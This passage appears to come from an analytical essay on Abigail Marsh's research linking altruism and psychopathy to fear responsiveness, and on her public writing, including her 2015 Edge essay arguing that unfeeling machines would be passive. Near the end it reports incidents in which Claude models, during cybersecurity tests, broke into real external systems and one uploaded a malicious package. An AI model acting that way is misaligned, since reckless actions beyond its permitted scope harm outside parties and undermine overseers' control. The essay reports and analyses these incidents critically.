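The researchers then measured social discounting, the tendency to give up less for people the more distant they are. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to someone they barely knew at number 100. They made a series of choices between keeping money and giving it up for a person at one of seven positions on the list. A simple formula describes the usual pattern:

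v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here N is the person's position on the list, v is the amount a participant would forgo for that person, V₀ is the amount before any discounting, and k is how steeply generosity falls. Suppose that V₀ is $80. A person with k = 0.04 and a person with k = 0.01 would forgo these amounts:

| Position on the list | k = 0.04 | k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77 | $79 |
| 10 | $57 | $73 |
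| 100 | $16 | $40 |

They treat their closest friend almost identically, but one gives a near-stranger two and a half times as much as the other does.

Only 275 people took this test, 217 altruists and 58 controls. Non-directed kidney donors, directed kidney donors, liver donors and aid workers all discounted less steeply than controls. For non-directed donors, the estimate implies a k about a quarter as large as the controls', though it could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to two-thirds. Heroic rescuers and marrow donors did not differ reliably from controls. All six comparisons used the same controls, so if those people happened to be a little less generous than most people, every group of altruists would look more generous by comparison.

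Even so, the direction is right, and it agrees with evidence from patients with damage to part of the amygdala. Kalenscher and colleagues found the opposite pattern in these patients, whose generosity fell unusually steeply. Rhoads and colleagues also asked two samples of about 200 American adults what altruists are like, and neither sample predicted the traits that distinguish them. This makes it less likely that the altruists were just living up to a popular image.

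### The caring continuum

Marsh and her co-authors concluded in 2014 that extraordinary altruism lies at one end of a continuum of caring, with psychopathy at the other end and most people in between. She compares this continuum to anxiety, where no sharp line separates an anxious person from someone with an anxiety disorder.

The donor studies are consistent with this but cannot establish it. They compare donors with a control group, while the evidence on psychopathy comes from separate studies of different people, often children. If one cause made psychopaths less responsive to distress and an unrelated cause made donors more responsive, the comparisons could look the same. A proper test would give the same tasks to people across the whole range and check whether responses to distress rise steadily from one end to the other. The 2025 Seattle study comes closest, but it included no extraordinary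 altruists.

A single continuum also implies that altruists of every kind should score low on psychopathy. Rhoads and colleagues gave their 554 participants a psychopathy questionnaire, and at most three of the six groups differed from controls. Some groups were too small to reveal much, but people may also have partly different reasons for running into burning buildings and for donating kidneys.

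All these altruists volunteered for the research as well as for the altruistic act, and people who enjoy discussing their altruism with psychologists may not be typical. Donors must also be healthy enough for surgery. More importantly, the researchers scanned donors after they had donated. Harold Mintz, a participant in the 2014 study, had given his kidney in 2000. Thinking of oneself as a donor for years, and in Mintz's case talking to schoolchildren about it, could change how a person responds to distress. The large 2023 study does not resolve this problem, because it measured traits and choices and did not include brain scans.

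Research on babies helps show whether responses to fear precede altruism. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* describes a study in which seven-month-olds saw an emotional face beside a neutral one and, at fourteen months, had six chances to help an adult. The babies who later helped most took a longer first look at fearful faces but then turned away from them sooner. Together these two habits accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in helping among about 60 babies. This pattern may be related to the low personal distress of adult altruists, who may also notice fear without becoming absorbed in it. However, the study could not measure the amygdala directly, because it lies too deep for the light-based method the researchers used, and small acts of help at fourteen months are very different from undergoing surgery for someone else.

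Marsh's laboratory has also tried to move people along the continuum. In *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023), donors and controls made social-discounting choices in a scanner, and some ordinary adults trained in loving-kindness meditation, which involves wishing other people well. In donors, activity in regions involved in social decisions tracked how much they valued other people's welfare. Georgetown University's *The neuroscience behind superhuman acts of generosity* concludes that extreme altruists "sincerely care", but a scan cannot prove that. The meditation made the choices feel harder, but it did not make anyone more generous or make their brain activity more like a donor's. This result is disappointing for anyone hoping to teach altruism, but it is weak evidence about whether people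 can change, because the study tested only one kind of training.

The amygdala is not the only brain region that merits attention. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of brain and body measurements, found that altruistic decisions engage a network of regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rather than a single centre. Marsh's later work on social discounting fits this finding better than the 2014 paper did.

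Nearly all the evidence on kidney donors comes from Marsh and her collaborators, so results from other laboratories are especially valuable. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* (Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Wilks in which people who had pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities were also unusually good at recognising fearful faces. The finding is useful support because such people often describe their giving as a matter of calculation.

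Wilks and colleagues then looked for the same skill in people who had become vegetarian as children while their families ate meat. They found no advantage among adults looking back on childhood or among children aged 8 to 11. But their test had only four fearful faces, and the adults in every group averaged about 3.8 correct answers, so there was almost no room for higher scores.

Marsh's recent collaborations have turned to the role of reasoning in altruism. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied kidney donors alongside effective altruists, who try to work out how their money or time can do the most good. In a follow-up, *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that one must choose between reasoning and empathy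 as explanations. Amormino and Marsh co-authored both papers. A role for reasoning would help to close the gap in the original argument, since a donor who never meets the recipient needs some way of getting from a statistic about kidney shortages to a person in trouble.

Abigail Marsh also co-authored a paper on a German experiment with oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. The lead author is Nina Marsh of the University of Oldenburg. In *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin during altruistic decision-making*, Nina Marsh, Jeske and colleagues (2026) report that the hormone's effects on altruistic choices depend on hardship early in life. If so, a person's place on the continuum may depend a good deal on childhood, as the link between maltreatment and worsening callousness in the Seattle study also suggests.

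## Writing for general readers and the Edge essay on machines

In 2012, Marsh asked in the online magazine Slate how far callous people are to blame for what they do if the capacity to care depends partly on the amygdala and partly on childhood. She has since written for general readers about thinking machines (2015), kidney donors (2016), the range from psychopathy to altruism (2017), and whether individualism makes people selfish (2018 and 2021). She often makes stronger claims in these pieces than in her research papers, and some go further than the evidence supports.

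### Brain abnormalities and criminal guilt

Marsh's 2012 Slate article *Less Guilty by Reason of Neurological Defect* begins in Las Vegas half an hour into the year 2000, when a drunk man grabs a young woman and breaks her nose after she slaps him. Near the end, Marsh reveals that she was the woman. She also describes how the brain produces rage. The periaqueductal gray coordinates self-defence and attack, and signals the amygdala and the hypothalamus, which adjust the body's response. Marsh writes that an electric current in a particular part of the hypothalamus can make a placid cat attack almost any creature within reach until the current stops, and she asks whether anyone would punish the cat.

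Her human example is Mark Larribus, who nearly killed his girlfriend's young daughter in a fury at her crying. A scan showed a tumour pressing on his amygdala and hypothalamus. Surgeons removed it, his rages stopped, and the authorities cleared him of all charges. This is one case, but the change after surgery is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across many people.

Psychopathy is a harder case because there is no tumour to remove. Marsh discusses an experiment, published in *Science*, in which trial judges recommended a sentence for an imaginary psychopath. Their sentences were more than a year shorter when they read that psychopathy had a biological basis in unusual amygdala function and activity of a gene called MAOA. Marsh objected that a shorter sentence would free an untreated, violent man sooner, and that the biology was wrong. The risky variant of MAOA makes people overreact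 to frustration and threat, whereas psychopathic people mostly underreact.

Her point about the biology is a good reason for courts to be careful with neuroscience, whatever one thinks about punishment. Her reasoning about blame is weaker. She writes that she is confident her attacker's brain was "somehow compromised", but her only evidence is that few men would have reacted as he did. If one outburst were enough to infer an abnormality, nearly every violent person could use Larribus's excuse. His case is persuasive because doctors found a specific cause and removing it ended the violence. Marsh hopes research will lead to treatments that make punishment unnecessary for some offenders, but she does not settle how long an untreatable psychopath should spend in prison.

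### The TED talk and *The Fear Factor*

Marsh gave her TED talk in Banff, Canada, in the summer of 2016. Georgetown University's *Marsh Delivers TED Talk on Altruism* (2016) quotes its message that compassion is at least as much a part of human nature as cruelty. But "I don't believe every human has the capacity for goodness," she told Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in *What Makes Nice People Nice*, adding that most people do. This is in some tension with the caring continuum, on which psychopathic people would have less of the capacity but not necessarily none.

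In August 2017 Big Questions Online, a website where scholars discussed broad questions about science, morality and religion, published an interview with Marsh. In *Are Humans Altruistic by Nature?*, Mills (2017) introduced her as arguing that there is a neurological explanation for why some people are more altruistic than others. She developed the argument in *The Fear Factor*, which came out later that year and was first titled *Good For Nothing* in Britain.

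The book connects her early finding about fear recognition with her scans of callous children and kidney donors. According to Learning and the Brain, she moved from the children to the donors by considering how psychopathic traits are distributed. The distribution looks like half of a bell curve, with many people at the low end and few at the high end. Marsh wondered whether the missing half consisted of unusually caring people, with extraordinary altruists at the far end. Her guess was productive, but the half-curve could also come from how the traits are measured. A questionnaire designed to detect callousness may have no questions that separate kind people from very kind ones, so both get the lowest score.

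Marsh traces caring for strangers to parental care. Many animals look after young that are not their own, a behavior called allomothering, and humans do it more than any other species. PopMatters quotes her view that some forms of it are "all but indistinguishable from extraordinary altruism".

She also reinterprets Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Most readers take the results as evidence of human cruelty, but Marsh points out that participants begged for the shocks to stop, and concludes that "compassion is a stronger force than obedience". That is hard to accept as a general rule, because 26 of the 40 participants in Milgram's first published version continued to the highest voltage. But fewer obeyed in later versions with the victim in the same room, as one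 would expect if visible distress restrains people.

In the last chapter, Marsh recommends humility about the importance of one's own welfare and tells readers who want to be more altruistic to simply start, because giving encourages more giving. She also prefers charities with well-supported results, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, to emotional online appeals. The advice is sensible, but it does not follow from the rest of the book, because someone who buys mosquito nets for unknown children does not see a frightened face, as they usually would in an online appeal.

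A review on the news site AzVision called the book's main idea persuasive but "a little too simplistic". The reviewer wanted Marsh to admit that brain scans may show correlation and not causation, since psychopathy might begin in a wider network of brain regions, or some people's amygdalas might be underactive because they underuse them. The reviewer also challenged her suggestion that intensive maternal care depended on the evolution of milk, since emperor penguins, Nile crocodiles and some octopuses are devoted parents without it. These are good counterexamples to the claim about milk, but they do much less to weaken the claim that caring for strangers grew out of caring for young.

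Other reviewers were warmer. The bookseller Bookends quotes The Wall Street Journal calling the book "a model of careful popular science writing", though publishers pick the most favorable lines from reviews. The psychologist Brett Pelham also praised it on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), but wrote that heroes and humanitarians, as well as kidney donors, have highly developed amygdalas. That claim goes well beyond Marsh's evidence, because her 2014 study had scanned only kidney donors, not heroes or humanitarians.

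Marsh's own summaries can also go further than the data. In an interview with National Geographic (2018), she said that psychopathic people "actually can't empathize" with other people's fear. She gave the example of a boy who had thrown a fake grenade into a building full of people. When she asked whether he felt bad, he called it a "total Kodak moment". However, the large meta-analysis of psychopathy and empathy found a moderate average difference with a great deal of overlap, not an inability to empathize.

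The book won a 2018 prize from SPSP. According to SPSP's *Book Prize for the Promotion of Social and Personality Science*, the award honours a psychologist's book that promotes public understanding of the field. The prize therefore recognises Marsh's skill in explaining the research and is not a judgement that the theory is right.

### Individualism and strangers

In *Could A More Individualistic World Also Be A More Altruistic One?*, an essay for the American broadcaster NPR, Marsh (2018) described individualism as a mixture of independence, free expression and less emphasis on close family ties. She argued that people in collectivist cultures are more likely to assume that a stranger will remain a stranger. Marsh conceded that there was no evidence that members of individualist cultures are more altruistic overall, and claimed only that they appear more altruistic towards strangers on average.

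Three years later, Marsh (2021) defended individualism in a New York Times essay, *Everyone Thinks Americans Are Selfish. They're Wrong*. She noted that large international surveys consistently rank the United States as the most individualist country. The essay drew on a *Psychological Science* study she had co-written, which, as Reason reported, found more altruistic generosity in more individualist societies.

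A measure of generosity to strangers leaves out help given to people the giver knows. A family that houses a cousin for a year may give up far more than one that sends $100 to a charity, but only the $100 would count. Individualist countries also tend to be rich, so a comparison of countries cannot easily show whether money or values make people generous. Still, the finding is evidence against the view that individualism must make people selfish.

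Marsh discusses the worldwide growth of generosity in a more recent Big Think video, *She studied extreme psychopaths. Here’s what it taught her about human nature*. Big Think's summary presents this growth as proof that individuals can change how altruistic they are, but average giving can rise without any change in character when people have more money or better ways to give. When Marsh's laboratory tried to change people with loving-kindness meditation, they did not become more generous.

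### Advocacy

Some of Marsh's public work is meant to change policy. Psychopathy Is, an organization she co-founded, aims to dispel myths about psychopathy and find money for better treatments, according to its website. Her position has changed since the Slate essay, which gave psychopaths as an example of criminals whose disorders can't be treated.

The organisation's wish to screen all children for callous-unemotional traits deserves more caution. Suppose that 2 per cent of children have severe traits and that a test correctly classifies 90 per cent of children with them and 90 per cent of those without. Among 1,000 children, it would correctly identify 18 and wrongly flag 98, so more than four in five of the families given bad news would be given it in error. Screening could still be worthwhile if a careful second assessment followed and early treatment worked, but a doctor should not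 tell parents much based on the first test alone.

Marsh also sits on the advisory boards of the National Kidney Donation Organization and 1Day Sooner, according to Georgetown University. 1Day Sooner represents volunteers for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy people to test vaccines or treatments. An article that Georgetown lists among links about Marsh's work argues that if people may give a kidney to a stranger, they should also be allowed to join such a trial for Covid-19. Kidney donors and trial volunteers both accept a medical risk to benefit others. The comparison was weakest early in the pandemic, when surgeons had decades of data on outcomes for kidney donors but nobody knew the long-term effects of Covid-19.

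### The Edge essay on thinking machines

Each year, Edge put one question to a large group of scientists, philosophers, artists and business people, and published their short answers together. In January 2015 it asked what they thought about machines that think. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) lists Marsh and many other psychologists, along with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the musician Brian Eno and contributors who worked on artificial intelligence, among them the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Marsh's study of kidney donors had attracted attention a few months earlier, but Edge doesn't say why it invited her.

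Marsh's essay is about a patient known as Elliott, whom the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made famous. Elliott had severe damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex after an operation to remove a brain tumour. He kept his memory, vocabulary and mathematical ability but lost much of his emotional capacity, and he struggled to decide what to eat for lunch or which colour of pen to use in his calendar. Her argument runs as follows:

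1. Elliott could still reason, but without emotion he could not decide.
2. To decide is to want one outcome more than another, and wanting is an emotion.
3. A machine that thinks but cannot feel therefore wants nothing.
4. Such a machine may solve problems, but it will not make decisions or act on them.
5. A machine that could feel would be able to act, so its makers must also give it the ability to care about others.

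Marsh concludes that people have "nothing to fear from machines that can think unless they can also feel". She compares an unfeeling machine to a severely depressed patient who stays in bed because he or she expects no pleasure from anything. The machine would remain "forever bedbound" rather than rise up against humanity. She thought it unlikely that anyone would build a machine with feelings soon, because neuroscientists were far from understanding how the brain produces feelings.

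### Does deciding require feeling?

Elliott's case is weaker evidence than the argument needs, because it shows only what happened when a human brain lost a part it had always relied on. A person who loses both legs cannot walk, but other things can travel without legs. To reach a conclusion about machines, Marsh would have to show that emotion is the only possible way to rank options, and the essay describes only how people do it.

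Elliott was not entirely passive, either. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, describes him as helpless before trivial decisions but also as irrationally inclined to take risks and impatient for rewards. Taking foolish risks is still making decisions, though bad ones. In the study by Kalenscher and colleagues, people with damage to the amygdala, which Marsh names as a main source of wanting, also still made choices about money.

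Damasio's own explanation, which Nerantzi quotes, was that Elliott could not assign different values to different options, so that his decision-making landscape was "hopelessly flat". In people, feelings may be what supplies the differences. A computer program can get them from numbers. The standard textbook approach to artificial intelligence is to build agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome:

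a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) U(o)

For each possible action a, the program multiplies the probability P of each possible outcome o by that outcome's score U and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a program has to book a doctor's appointment, one of the tasks Elliott could not manage. An appointment this week scores 10, one next week scores 4 and none scores 0. Clinic A offers a 50 per cent chance of an appointment this week and otherwise none, for a total of 5. Clinic B offers a 30 per cent chance of one this week and a 70 per cent chance of one next week, for a total of 5.8, so the program books with Clinic B. If the totals were equal, it could pick at random.

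Marsh argues that no numerical formula can tell a person whether to prefer an apple or an orange. She is right in the sense that no formula can show which fruit is objectively better, but a program can choose between them using whatever scores a programmer gives it. Modern AI agents don't compare scores like this at every step, but their training favours actions that complete tasks, which also gives them a way to prefer one action to another.

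By 2026 such agents could complete some long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Finishing work of that length requires a model to choose between approaches many times and change course when something fails.

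Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a more worrying kind of activity in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

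If these models have no feelings, the prediction that such machines would be passive was wrong. But the incidents do not show machines rebelling, since people had given the models their tasks and nothing suggests that the models wanted power or freedom. The incidents are therefore consistent with a narrower version of Marsh's claim, that a machine without feelings will not rebel on its own account. Even so, a model can harm people without rebelling, for example by breaking into their systems.

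Marsh could reply that the models never decided anything. Her essay distinguishes solving problems from making decisions, and perhaps an agent that spends a day writing software, or breaks into a company's network, is only solving a problem that somebody else wanted solved. That would preserve her premise but make it less reassuring, because if breaking into a network doesn't count as a decision, machines that make no decisions can still be dangerous. Marsh's Slate essay had already described a cat that attacks without deliberating because it has an electrode in its brain.

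Alternatively, the models may have something that functions as wanting. They keep working towards a goal, prefer some results to others and try again after failures, whether or not they experience anything. If that counts as wanting, Marsh was right that action requires wanting but wrong that wanting requires feeling, and her warning about machines that do not care already applies. Sam Harris, whose answer Edge printed directly after hers, thought that consciousness might make no difference, and argued that a highly intelligent machine could develop goals incompatible with human ones either way. This is a better starting point for judging danger, because people can see goals in a machine's behaviour but do not know how to test it for feelings.

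### Psychopaths, sharks and dolphins

Newspapers have often compared machines that pursue goals without caring about anyone to psychopaths. Nerantzi, a legal scholar at the European University Institute, sees some merit in the comparison. She argues that AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but are good at finding means to an end. By psychopaths she means the "successful" kind, who are strategic and self-controlled, rather than impulsive offenders. She acknowledges that the lack of moral emotions has different causes, because psychopaths are conscious people who could in principle feel guilt, whereas there is not enough evidence that AI systems can feel anything.

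The comparison is useful against Marsh's argument because it separates feeling from acting. Marsh feared a machine that had desires of its own but no concern for others. Nerantzi's agent has no desires of its own but can still do harm, because it selects actions to reach a goal it has been given. But Nerantzi calls the type shared by the psychopath and the machine "self-interested", a term that fits a psychopath better than a machine that cannot choose or reconsider its goals.

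Nerantzi is mainly interested in responsibility, the subject of Marsh's first essay for Slate. Some philosophers think that nobody can be a full moral agent without moral emotions. If lacking those emotions excuses a machine, it would seem to excuse a psychopath too, unless some other difference between them, such as consciousness, matters. And if courts are right to punish psychopaths, not feeling guilt cannot by itself excuse machines. Nerantzi does not try to settle the matter, but the comparison makes it easier to see how an answer about one affects the other.

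Marsh's remedy was to build "mechanical dolphins rather than sharks". She wrote that both animals can feel, but only dolphins feel for others, and that dolphins frequently protect human swimmers. She suggested that this concern began with the brain systems that keep parents looking after their young. The evidence about dolphins is not very strong, because swimmers whom dolphins pushed out to sea would not have survived to report it. But the distinction between feeling and feeling for others is sound, and it does not depend on the claim about passivity.

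In another answer in the same collection, the psychologist Crockett hoped that machines could overcome the limits of human empathy by measuring people's preferences on a common scale, so that a society could weigh everyone's welfare fairly. Such a machine would understand people very well but would not necessarily care about them, and the same measurements would help a swindler choose a victim.

Marsh did not explain how to make a machine care. Parental care is an incomplete model, since parents put their own children first. A mother bear is dangerous to strangers because she cares about her cubs, and a machine that cared in the ordinary human way might protect its owner even when that harmed everyone else. The kidney donors in Marsh's later research may be a better model, because they agree more than other people do that everyone's welfare counts equally.
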